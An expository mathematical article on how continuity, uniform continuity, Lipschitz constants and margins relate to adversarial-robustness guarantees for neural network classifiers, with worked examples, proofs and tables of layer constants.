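# Uniform continuity and robustness guarantees for neural network classifiers

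## What does it mean for a small input change to have a bounded effect everywhere?

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or news articles, into a fixed list of classes. A score function F turns the input x into one number per class, F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score as the label, f(x) = argmaxᵢ Fᵢ(x). The score function is continuous, which roughly means that the scores change gradually, without jumps, as the input changes gradually. The label, however, stays the same over a whole region of inputs and switches abruptly at the region's edge, the decision boundary.

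An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier labels it wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They altered photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice.

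A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a single-step method that needs much less computation. It computes how the network's error responds to each pixel value, then changes every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error. With ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the method changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example.

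Text classifiers have the same weakness. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that reads news items character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an item about the anniversary of a South African township switched the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. When the attack could alter up to a tenth of the characters, it produced wrong labels with at least 90% confidence for more than nine items in ten. Human readers did almost as well on the altered text, with median accuracy falling from 87.49% to 85.71%.

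Random noise is far less harmful than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Average performance under typical disturbances is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, and a guarantee has to cover every small change at every input. Mathematical analysis has several conditions for this, ordered by strength.

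### Continuity, uniform continuity and the Lipschitz constant

Whether an input change is small depends on the metric, a rule d that gives a distance between any two inputs. The distance d(x, y) is never negative, is zero only when x = y, and is the same in both directions. Going through a third point never makes the distance shorter, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). For images, d can be Euclidean distance or the largest change to any single pixel value, which Goodfellow and colleagues used. For two texts of equal length, it can be the number of positions at which they differ, so "mood" and "mooP" are at distance 1. Outputs also need a metric, written ρ below. For plain numbers, both d and ρ are |x − y|.

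A function f is continuous at a point x if, for every tolerated output change ε, there is some input distance δ that keeps the output within ε of f(x):

∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀y: d(x, y) < δ ⇒ ρ(f(x), f(y)) < ε.

(The signs ∀ and ∃ stand for "for every" and "there is".) Here x comes first and δ second, so each point may have its own δ, and nothing stops these distances from shrinking towards zero as x moves around. Uniform continuity forbids that. One δ has to serve the whole domain:

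∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀x ∀y: d(x, y) < δ ⇒ ρ(f(x), f(y)) < ε.

UCLA's *MATH 131BH notes* (2026) describe the difference between ordinary and uniform continuity as a swap of two quantifiers. In uniform continuity, δ is chosen before x, rather than after it as in ordinary continuity.

Neither formula tells how δ depends on ε. The modulus of continuity does. It is the largest output change possible for inputs at most t apart:

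ω(t) = sup { ρ(f(x), f(y)) : d(x, y) ≤ t },

where "sup" is the least upper bound. A function is uniformly continuous exactly when ω(t) shrinks to zero along with t. Since the exact ω is often out of reach, the UCLA notes also give the name to any continuous, non-decreasing function that starts at zero and bounds the output change from above.

The strictest condition of the ladder requires ω to stay under a straight line. A function is Lipschitz if there is a number L with

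ρ(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) for all x and y,

and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. The safe distance is then simple arithmetic: to keep the output change below ε, stay closer than δ = ε/L. Every Lipschitz function is therefore uniformly continuous, and every uniformly continuous function is continuous at each point. Both implications run one way only, as two school functions show.

### Squares and square roots

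Take f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The difference of two squares factors, and two numbers in this interval add up to at most 2, so

|x² − y²| = |x + y| · |x − y| ≤ 2|x − y|.

For f(x) = x² on [0, 1], the outputs at two points differ by at most twice the distance between the points. Lebl (2025) uses this bound in *Introduction to Real Analysis, Volume I* to prove that f is uniformly continuous. The bound also means that f is Lipschitz with L = 2. The exact modulus of continuity, which is the largest output change between inputs at most t apart, is ω(t) = 2t − t². This change occurs between 1 − t and 1, at the right-hand end of the interval, where the curve is steepest.

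On the whole real line the same formula loses its uniform bound. Compare the inputs n and n + 1/n. As n grows they draw together, since their distance is 1/n. Their outputs differ by

(n + 1/n)² − n² = 2 + 1/n²,

which is always more than 2. Whatever δ someone proposes for ε = 2, a large enough n defeats it. Continuity at each separate point survives, but at a rising price. To keep the output within 1 of its starting value, the input may move by about 0.41 at x = 1, by 0.05 at x = 10 and by only 0.0005 at x = 1,000. The argument is an instance of a general test in the textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I*: a function is uniformly continuous exactly when any two sequences of inputs that draw together have outputs that draw together too.

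The two cases use the same formula, x², on different domains. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact, and by the Heine–Cantor theorem every continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous. The bound still depends on the interval. From −3 to 2, the change in output can approach six times the distance between inputs, and from 0 to B it can approach 2B times that distance. A function can also be uniformly continuous on an unbounded domain. *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* shows that for x²/(x² + 1), which flattens out far from zero, δ = ε/2 works on the entire line.

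The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 separates the two upper conditions. For all u and v there,

|√u − √v| ≤ √|u − v|,

with equality when v = 0, so the modulus is ω(t) = √t. That shrinks to zero with t, and δ = ε² works everywhere. Yet no Lipschitz constant exists. Between 0 and 1/n the output rises by 1/√n over a distance of 1/n, a ratio of √n, and this ratio outgrows any L. The lack of a Lipschitz constant has a practical cost. Holding the output change of x² under 0.001 takes a distance of 0.0005, whereas the square root needs one millionth. All the trouble sits at zero: on any stretch that begins at some a > 0, the square root is Lipschitz with constant 1/(2√a).

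### One distance, a useful distance, a stable label

Three questions about a classifier are easy to confuse: whether the same limit on input change works for every input, how large that limit is, and whether it keeps the label fixed or only keeps the scores close. A favourable answer to one does not settle the others.

A single distance that works at every input may give little protection, as a linear model shows. Its score is w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n pixels and weights of average absolute value m. This bound holds at every image, so the model is Lipschitz, with constant mn when distance means the largest change to any pixel value. But the bound grows with the number of pixels, and an attacker can reach it exactly by moving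 each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model, logistic regression, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are almost pure black and white.

A network's scores are continuous, but they can change very steeply with the input. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that networks learn mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent", but this should not be read literally, since the same paper derives finite Lipschitz bounds for AlexNet's layers. They also noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, while a large one does not prove that any exist.

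The label can switch even when the scores change slowly. Suppose that an input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and that the two classes have scores x and 1 − x, each with Lipschitz constant 1. A step from 0.501 to 0.499 changes each score by only 0.002, but it flips the label. At x = 0.9, the input has to move by 0.4 before the classes tie, because the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest, is larger there. A bound on how fast the scores change guarantees that the label stays the same only where the margin is large enough. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for the same reason, no classifier on ordinary Euclidean space that uses more than one label can be Lipschitz in the strict sense. Engineers who call a classifier "Lipschitz" mean that its score function is Lipschitz.

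*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) measured how often trained networks satisfy each of these properties. The tests covered balls of a fixed radius around individual test images, not all possible inputs, and used Marabou, a program that tries to prove statements about a network. One network classified small pictures of clothing, and its training penalised violations of a Lipschitz condition. Marabou proved that the scores stayed within the chosen tolerance throughout the ball for 100% of the test images, but that the correct label kept the highest score for only 34%. For a similar network trained on traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Some of the gap may be ordinary error, since an image that the network already misclassifies automatically fails the label test. Even so, bounded scores were clearly much easier to obtain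 than stable, correct labels. The chosen Lipschitz condition held for none of the images, even though the training had aimed at it.

### Robust, and provably robust

A classifier is robust at an input x, up to distance r, if f(y) = f(x) for every y with d(x, y) ≤ r. *MACER* (2020) calls the distance at which the label first changes the robust radius. This radius is hard to find. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, deciding whether a given radius is safe is NP-complete, and exact methods can take exponential time. In practice, people use a certified radius instead, which is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of label. It may be far smaller than the robust radius but can never exceed it.

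Certified accuracy at radius r summarizes this for a whole model. It is the fraction of test inputs that the model labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. The label must be correct because a certificate guarantees only stability. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), whose certificates hold only with high probability, reserves the term for the true fraction of correct and stable inputs and calls its measured fraction "approximate".

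An invented test set of five images, with r = 0.10, shows how the common measures relate:

| Image | Label correct | Robust radius | Attack within 0.10 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.30 | fails | 0.15 |
| B | yes | 0.12 | fails | 0.04 |
| C | yes | 0.05 | fails | 0.03 |
| D | yes | 0.02 | succeeds | 0.01 |
| E | no | 0.40 | not tried | 0.25 |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%. Accuracy under attack is 60%, because the attack misses the adversarial example near C. The true robust accuracy is 40% (A and B), and the certified accuracy is 20% (A alone). If the proofs are valid, the four figures always keep this order, though some can be equal, so true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

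How much an attack overestimates robustness depends on how thoroughly it searches. Casadio and colleagues also sampled random points around their images. The samples showed no violations of bounded score change and a violation rate below 2% for a strict version of label stability, but the researchers call these figures deceptive. Published results for robust models usually rely on much stronger searches. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares models built to resist changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These models correctly label 82–94% of clean images and 27–64% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The second range is still an upper limit, which a better attack could lower.

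Robustness and provability are independent properties. Adversarial training, which feeds a network attacked inputs while it learns, often gives good resistance to attack, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) observes that the resulting networks are generally difficult to certify. Such a network may be robust at many inputs even though no one can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify at every input, because a short formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, but if those distances are small, the certificates cover only very small input changes.

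## When does continuity alone give a uniform bound?

The function x² has one safe distance for all inputs in [0, 1] because that interval is compact. The same is true of any continuous function on a compact set, by the Heine–Cantor theorem.

### The Heine–Cantor theorem

An open ball around a point x is the set of all points closer to x than some radius. A set is open if each of its points has a ball around it that lies inside the set. An open cover of K is a collection of open sets, possibly infinitely many, that together contain every point of K. The set K is compact if every open cover has a finite subcover, meaning that finitely many of its sets together contain all of K.

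The Heine–Cantor theorem states that a continuous function from a compact metric space K to any metric space is uniformly continuous. Dirichlet proved this for a closed interval in his 1852 lectures, implicitly using finite subcovers. The general proof fixes a tolerance ε > 0 and has four steps.

1. By continuity, each point x in K has its own distance δₓ > 0 such that ρ(f(x), f(y)) < ε/2 whenever d(x, y) < δₓ.
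2. Around each x, draw the open ball of radius δₓ/2. Every point lies in its own ball, so the balls cover K.
3. Because K is compact, finitely many of these balls, centred at x₁, …, xₙ, already cover K. Let δ be the smallest of the n radii δₓ₁/2, …, δₓₙ/2. It is positive.
4. Take any y and z in K with d(y, z) < δ. The point y lies in one of the n balls, say the one around xᵢ, so d(y, xᵢ) < δₓᵢ/2. By the triangle inequality, d(z, xᵢ) < δ + δₓᵢ/2 ≤ δₓᵢ. Both outputs are therefore within ε/2 of f(xᵢ), and within ε of each other.

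The proof uses compactness only in step 3, where it is essential. A finite set of positive numbers has a positive minimum, but an infinite set may not, since 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... get arbitrarily close to zero. Step 2 halves the radii because the second point may lie just outside the ball that contains the first.

### Images fill a compact cube

An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, n = 3,072. By the Heine–Borel theorem, a set in finite-dimensional Euclidean space is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded. The cube is bounded because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and closed because it includes its faces, where some pixel values are exactly 0 or 1. The cube is therefore compact, so any network with continuous scores is uniformly continuous on it, whatever the network's depth, weights or training.

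Both conditions are necessary. The function x² is not uniformly continuous on the whole line, which is closed but unbounded. Nor is 1/x on the interval (0, 1], which is bounded but not closed because it leaves out zero. The inputs 1/n and 1/(n + 1) are only 1/(n(n + 1)) apart, yet their outputs, n and n + 1, always differ by 1. To keep the output change below 1, an input x can move toward zero only by less than x²/(1 + x). This limit is 0.5 at x = 1, about 0.009 at x = 0.1 and about 0.0001 at x = 0.01.

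Step 3 of the proof fails for 1/x on (0, 1]. Each ball around a point x stops short of zero, so any finite number of balls leaves a gap next to zero. Adding zero to the domain would make it compact, but no value at zero would make 1/x continuous there. The square root does extend continuously to zero, so it is uniformly continuous on (0, 1] even though this domain is not compact. Restricting the domain to [a, 1] for some a > 0 also makes 1/x uniformly continuous, since it is Lipschitz there with constant 1/a², which is 10,000 for a = 0.01.

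Compactness is sufficient but not quite necessary. In *Universally uniformly continuous metric spaces*, Gensterblum, Qi and Wong (2017) describe exactly the domains on which every continuous function is uniformly continuous. The limit points, which are those with other points of the domain arbitrarily close to them, must form a compact set. For any fixed distance, the points farther than that from the set must keep a minimum gap between them. Mathematicians already knew these domains as Atsuji spaces. On the real line, such a domain is always a compact set together with a set of points that keep a minimum gap. The survey *Topics in uniform continuity* (2011) gives domains made up only of separated points as its example of non-compact spaces of this kind.

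Euclidean space does not meet this description, because every point is a limit point and the whole space is not compact. Some continuous functions on it are not uniformly continuous, so a uniform bound there requires a stronger condition on the function than continuity.

### Inputs with a minimum gap

Stored 8-bit images occupy only the points of the cube whose pixel values are 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1, so two different images differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel. Similarly, if the distance between strings of tokens (units of text such as words or pieces of words) is the number of changed tokens, two different strings are at least 1 apart, however long they are.

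On such a domain every function is uniformly continuous. For 8-bit images, choose δ = 1/256 and measure distance by the largest change to any pixel value. No other image is closer than δ to a given image, so the output change is zero, which is below any ε > 0. The argument doesn't depend on the function, so it holds for a good classifier, for labels drawn at random, and even for the label f(x), which jumps at the decision boundary.

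A function on single-pixel images that outputs 1 if the stored value is odd and 0 if it is even is uniformly continuous, and even Lipschitz with constant 255. But the smallest possible change to the image always flips the output, so no function could be less robust. More generally, Quigley and Maynard (2026) prove in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that if distinct inputs are at least δ₀ apart, the modulus of continuity is zero below δ₀ and can be as large as the whole range of outputs from δ₀ onwards. If that range is finite, dividing it by δ₀ gives a Lipschitz constant valid for every function on the domain.

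A continuous function on isolated points need not be uniformly continuous if the points have no minimum gap. Quigley and Maynard consider the inputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with output 0 at 1/n for even n and 1 for odd n. The function is continuous because each input is isolated, but it is not uniformly continuous, because the distance between neighbouring inputs shrinks to zero while their outputs stay 1 apart. Gensterblum and colleagues obtain the same domain by changing the metric on the positive integers. Every function on these integers is uniformly continuous under the usual distance |a − b|, but some are not under |1/a − 1/b|, even though each integer is still isolated. Whether there is a minimum gap therefore depends on the metric as well as the data.

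For separated inputs, it is useful to measure how much the output changes at distances that can actually occur between inputs. Dölz and Multerer (2025) study this for finite data sets in *Data-intrinsic approximation in metric spaces*. They observe that any function on finitely many data points is trivially uniformly continuous, and they instead use the discrete modulus of continuity, which is the largest output difference between data points at most t apart. For the odd-or-even function, this modulus jumps to its maximum of 1 at t = 1/255, which shows how fragile the function is. A modulus computed from a sample can underestimate but never overestimate the modulus on the full domain, because enlarging the sample only adds pairs. It therefore cannot guarantee a bound for images outside the sample.

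### Layers on unbounded inputs

For many networks, a uniform bound requires neither compactness nor a minimum gap, because each layer is Lipschitz on the whole space. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Its outputs at x and y differ by W(x − y), whose length is at most ‖W‖ times the length of x − y. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector. Convolutional layers are also affine. The ReLU unit keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it never increases the difference between two numbers. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is also Lipschitz.

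If one Lipschitz layer has constant L₁ and the next has L₂, their composition is Lipschitz with a constant of at most L₁L₂. A network of three affine layers with spectral norms 2, 3 and 1.5, with ReLU units between them, therefore has a constant of at most 9. Moving any input by less than 0.01 changes the scores by less than 0.09. A residual block, which adds a layer's output to its own input, has a constant of at most 1 + L, where L is the layer's constant.

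The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects and proves Lipschitz constants for the common activation functions. It also corrects the value of 1 that earlier papers gave for both softmax and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The exact constants are 1/2 for softmax and 1/4 for the sigmoid. The earlier value is a valid upper bound, but it makes the guaranteed distance smaller than necessary. The constants in the table are for Euclidean distance, and the entries for blocks with weights assume that the weights do not cancel.

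| Layer | Uniformly continuous on unbounded inputs? | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Affine or convolutional | yes | spectral norm of the weights |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | yes | 1 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 1/4 |
| Swish, x · sigmoid(x) | yes | about 1.1 |
| GELU | yes | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | yes | 1/2 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | yes | 1 |
| Residual block | yes, if the inner layer is Lipschitz | at most 1 + the inner layer's constant |
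| RMSNorm with gain g and stabilizer ε > 0 | yes | g/√ε |
| Squared ReLU | no | none |
| Product of two affine outputs | no | none |
| SwiGLU without input normalization | no | none |
| Rounding, hard threshold | no (not even continuous) | none |

The exceptions in the lower part of the table mostly involve multiplication. For two real-valued functions f and g,

|f(x)g(x) − f(y)g(y)| ≤ |f(x)| · |g(x) − g(y)| + |g(y)| · |f(x) − f(y)|.

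If f and g are uniformly continuous and bounded, their product is also uniformly continuous, because each function can magnify changes in the other only by a limited factor. If f is unbounded, it can greatly magnify even a tiny change in g, so the product may not be uniformly continuous. For example, f(x) = g(x) = x is uniformly continuous on the real line, but the product x² is not.

A product of two uniformly continuous functions can fail to be uniformly continuous even if one of them is bounded. A gate is a factor, often a sigmoid, that controls how much of a signal passes through. In the function v · sigmoid(u), u controls the gate and v is the signal. At v = n, moving u from 0 to 1/n changes the output by about 1/4 however large n is, so the function is not uniformly continuous. Bouziad and Sukhacheva (2019), in *Preservation of uniform continuity under pointwise product*, prove a general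 theorem which implies that, on Euclidean space, every unbounded, uniformly continuous function has a bounded, uniformly continuous partner such that their product is not uniformly continuous. Some products with an unbounded factor are still uniformly continuous. Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x), but the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero, so the slope never exceeds about 1.1.

Such products are common in current language models. SwiGLU is a gated block that applies Swish to one affine transform of its input and multiplies the result, coordinate by coordinate, by a second affine transform. With one input and unit weights, it computes x² · sigmoid(x). This is almost exactly x² for large x, so the pairs n and n + 1/n rule out a uniform bound here just as they do for x². *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that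 use SwiGLU. Dot-product attention, another central part of these models, has no global Lipschitz constant either.

One way to recover a bound for a gated block is to confine its input to a compact set. *Hista and Numca* (2026) does this in a stability proof for language-model layers, since SwiGLU's slope is unbounded on the whole space but bounded on any compact subset. Image classifiers meet this condition automatically. Their pixels stay in the cube, and continuous functions map compact sets to compact sets, so the inputs to every later layer also stay in a compact set. Gating therefore does not affect the Heine–Cantor guarantee for images, but it becomes a problem when the network's inputs have no fixed limits, as with some raw measurements.

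The other way is to normalize. RMSNorm divides a vector by √(ε + r²), where r is the root mean square of its coordinates and the stabilizer ε is a small positive constant, and multiplies the result by a gain g. The output then stays bounded for every input. The stabilizer is essential because without it a single number x becomes g · x/|x|, which sends 0.001 to g and −0.001 to −g. With g = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the Lipschitz constant is still large, at about 316.

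*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) shows which blocks need normalization. Two affine layers with a ReLU between them have a Lipschitz bound without it, but Pethick's bounds for SwiGLU, squared ReLU, attention and gated blocks all assume a normalized input. If a SwiGLU block has a normalizer with g = 1 and ε = 1, an output matrix of spectral norm at most 1, and two other matrices with spectral norms at most s and row norms at most r, its Lipschitz constant is at most about 1.05 · √d · r · s, where d is the number of input coordinates. With d = 4,096 and r = s = 1, that is about 67.

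### What the theorem leaves open

The Heine–Cantor theorem shows that a safe distance exists, but not how large it is. Continuity gives no formula for the distances δₓ, and compactness puts no limit on the size of the finite subcover. Checking every ball to find the smallest radius is infeasible for images. Suppose every ball had radius 0.1, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel value. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, each ball would fill at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube's volume, so a cover would need at least 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. The smallest number of balls of radius r needed for a cover, which Dölz and Multerer call the covering number, grows like r⁻ᵈ in d dimensions.

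Some proofs only need a uniform bound to exist. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), for example, constructs networks whose behaviour interval arithmetic can check. The construction needs a distance within which the target function changes by less than a chosen amount, and the Heine–Cantor theorem guarantees that one exists. A robustness guarantee for a particular classifier needs the actual value of such a distance, which the theorem does not give.

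The safe distance also depends on the network. The function sigmoid(kx), where k is a positive weight, rises from 0.25 to 0.75 as x goes from −(ln 3)/k to (ln 3)/k. Half of its output range therefore fits into an input change of about 2.2/k.

| Weight k | Input change that moves the output by 0.5 | Lipschitz constant k/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00022 | 2,500 |
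| 1,000,000 | 0.0000022 | 250,000 |

Every function in this family is Lipschitz on the whole line, but at k = 1,000,000 an input change of about 0.0000022 can change the output by 0.5. Once k exceeds about 560, one step of an 8-bit pixel value, 1/255, can do the same. The modulus of continuity is tanh(kt/4), which goes to zero with t for any fixed k but approaches 1 as k grows for any fixed t > 0. No single δ therefore works for the whole family, and a network with one sigmoid unit and an unrestricted weight can represent every function in it.

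The property that the family lacks is equicontinuity. A family ℱ of functions is (uniformly) equicontinuous if one distance works for all its members at once:

∀ε > 0 ∃δ > 0 ∀f ∈ ℱ ∀x ∀y: d(x, y) < δ ⇒ ρ(f(x), f(y)) < ε.

Uniform continuity lets δ depend on the function but not on the point, while equicontinuity requires a δ that depends on neither. If all networks of a given type are equicontinuous, one guarantee holds for every one of them and doesn't have to be worked out again after each training run, as it would with uniform continuity alone.

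A finite family of uniformly continuous functions is always equicontinuous, because for any ε, the smallest of the functions' δs works for all of them. Technically, this covers all the networks of a given design that a computer can store, since each weight has a fixed number of bits and so there are only finitely many possible settings. But the result is as uninformative as the one for 8-bit images, because δ has to be small enough for the steepest network that the number format allows.

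A limit on the weights gives a more informative result. *Shallow neural network yields regularization for ill-posed inverse problems* (2025) considers networks with one layer of ReLU units. The output is an average of the units, each multiplied by an outer weight, and the absolute values of the weights and bias inside each unit add up to 1. If the average absolute outer weight is at most Q, then

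|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ Q · ‖x − y‖∞,

where ‖x − y‖∞ is the largest change to any coordinate. The bound holds for any number of units, so δ = ε/Q works for the entire family. The sigmoids lack such a limit, because k can be as large as one likes.

By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a set of continuous real-valued functions on a compact domain is compact exactly when it is closed, bounded and equicontinuous, with the distance between two functions measured by their largest difference. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) applies this to the set of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L and value 0 at the origin. Every function in this set is within ε/2 of some function on a finite list, so a network size that can approximate each function on the list to within ε/2 is enough to approximate the whole set to within ε. If ε is small, no finite list comes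 this close to all the sigmoids, because two sigmoids with very different weights k differ by almost 0.5 just beside zero.

A limit such as Q or L lets an engineer set the safe distance before training, though it does not make that distance large. Randomized smoothing provides a limit without restricting the weights. It averages a classifier's outputs over random noise added to the input, and all the averaged classifiers share a bound that depends on the noise level, however steep the underlying networks are.

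## Can the predicted label be stable everywhere?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change, but people usually act on the label. The ideal guarantee would be one radius r > 0 such that no perturbation of size r or less changes the label of any input. On the cube of images, only a classifier that gives every image the same label has this property.

### A walk between two labels

Suppose two images a and b have different labels. The straight line between them lies inside the cube, and we can divide it into equal steps shorter than r. Since a and b have different labels, the two ends of at least one step must also have different labels. The images at those ends are less than r apart, so r is not a safe radius at either of them.

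For r = 8/255, measured by the largest change to any pixel value, 32 steps are always enough, because no pixel value has to change by more than 1. Repeated halving finds a step where the label changes. The label at the midpoint differs from the label of at least one end, so the search continues in that half, and five halvings leave a single step. Anyone who can query the classifier can therefore produce two almost identical images with different labels. These images may not look natural, since an image halfway between a frog and a lorry is a blend of the two.

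The argument works on every connected domain, meaning one that does not split into two disjoint, non-empty open sets. A point is reachable if a walk from a can get to it in steps shorter than r. The set of reachable points is open, because one more step leads from a reachable point to any point closer to it than r. The set of unreachable points is also open, because if any point closer than r to an unreachable point y were reachable, one more step would lead to y. Since the domain is connected, one of these two sets must be empty. The point a is reachable, so every point is, including b.

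8-bit images do not form a connected set, but the walk still works if r is at least 1/255, since it can change each pixel value one unit at a time. Similarly, replacing one token at a time can turn any text into any other text of the same length. If every string of tokens counts as an input, then for any classifier that uses two labels on texts of that length, some single-token replacement must change the label.

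*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the result for real-valued and for discrete inputs. It gives the example of a linear model trained on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The model's label changes at about 0.6946, so the training point 0.7 has a safe radius of about 0.0054. The radius shrinks to zero as the input approaches 0.6946.

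From this Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of a classifier with more than one label, and that competitions are wrong to declare networks robust after checking sampled inputs. This conclusion is too strong, because a proof that covers a ball around one photograph is valid for that photograph regardless of how the classifier behaves elsewhere. But the argument does show that we can't infer the same safe radius at every input from safe test inputs, however many we check.

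### Sets of labels, and an extra label

The same obstacle appears if we treat the label as the output of a function and set the distance between any two different labels to 1. The label is then continuous at x exactly when it is constant in some ball around x. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that a classifier on a box [−M, M]ⁿ is continuous only if it is constant. If a continuous classifier used two or more labels, the inputs with each label would form an open set, and these disjoint sets would cover the box. This is impossible because the box is connected.

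So a classifier with two labels has no common radius, and at least one input has no safe radius at all. On a compact box, each of these failures implies the other, by the Heine–Cantor theorem. On other domains, there can be no common radius even when every input has a safe radius. For example, suppose the inputs are the rational numbers and the label depends on whether x is above √2. Every input has the positive safe radius |x − √2|, because √2 is not rational, but these radii get arbitrarily close to zero.

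Zhou and colleagues also conclude that, in the standard theory of computing with real numbers, no program can return the exact label for every real input unless the label never changes. Programs in this theory read their input to greater and greater precision and can compute only continuous functions. At the decision boundary, a program might keep reading digits forever.

One remedy is to return a set of possible labels. A set-valued classifier counts as robust if a sufficiently small change to the input never adds a label to the set. For example, a classifier on [−1, 1] that returns c₁ up to and including 0, and c₂ above 0, can be repaired by returning {c₁, c₂} at 0 and keeping the single label everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues prove that every classifier on a box has a tightest repaired version. Unless the original classifier is constant, every repaired version must return several labels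 somewhere. The tightest one does so only on the decision boundary, which typically has zero volume. It is not known whether a program can compute the tightest version in general, so practical versions return several labels over a wider region.

The tightest version still lacks a common radius, since −0.001 and 0.001 receive different single labels. A fixed-width band of uncertain inputs solves this. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds a label that means "cannot certify". The classifier gives an ordinary label only if that label provably holds for every input within distance ε/2. Two inputs at most ε apart then never receive different ordinary labels, because the point halfway between them would need both. However, a small change can still push an input into the band, where the classifier gives no useful answer.

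### The radius that a margin guarantees

Deciding which inputs should get an ordinary label requires a safe radius for each input, which we can calculate from the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the score function F has Lipschitz constant L, using Euclidean distance for both inputs and score vectors. Let i be the label at x and j any other class. Changing the input by δ changes the scores by Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x), so the lead of class i over class j changes by Δᵢ − Δⱼ.

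The lead shrinks most, for a given length of Δ, when Fᵢ falls and Fⱼ rises by the same amount s while the other scores stay put. Then Δ has length √2 · s and the lead shrinks by 2s, which is √2 times the length. In every case, therefore,

|Δᵢ − Δⱼ| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The lead over every other class starts at the margin or above. Class i therefore keeps the highest score as long as

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

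In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this radius to certify image classifiers. Brau and colleagues give a version for all p-norms, in which only the factor √2 changes. It becomes 1 if distance is the sum of the absolute changes and 2 if distance is the largest single change. If each score has its own Lipschitz constant Kᵢ, then Kᵢ + Kⱼ can replace √2 · L, as in Leino and colleagues. The exact Lipschitz constant of the difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ is never larger than either of these, so it gives the largest radius of the three.

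With a margin of 3 and L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 3/1.414, or about 2.12. If L is 100 instead, the radius is 0.0212. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 2.12 allows every pixel value to change by almost ten 8-bit units at once. A radius of 0.0212 allows every value to change by about a tenth of a unit, which is too small to store in an 8-bit image. Alternatively, it allows a single value to change by five units.

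Neither a large margin nor a small Lipschitz constant means much alone, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number changes both in proportion:

| Scores | Margin | L | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle network | 3 | 1 | 2.12 |
| The same scores × 100 | 300 | 100 | 2.12 |
| Steep network | 3 | 100 | 0.0212 |
| The same scores ÷ 100 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.0212 |

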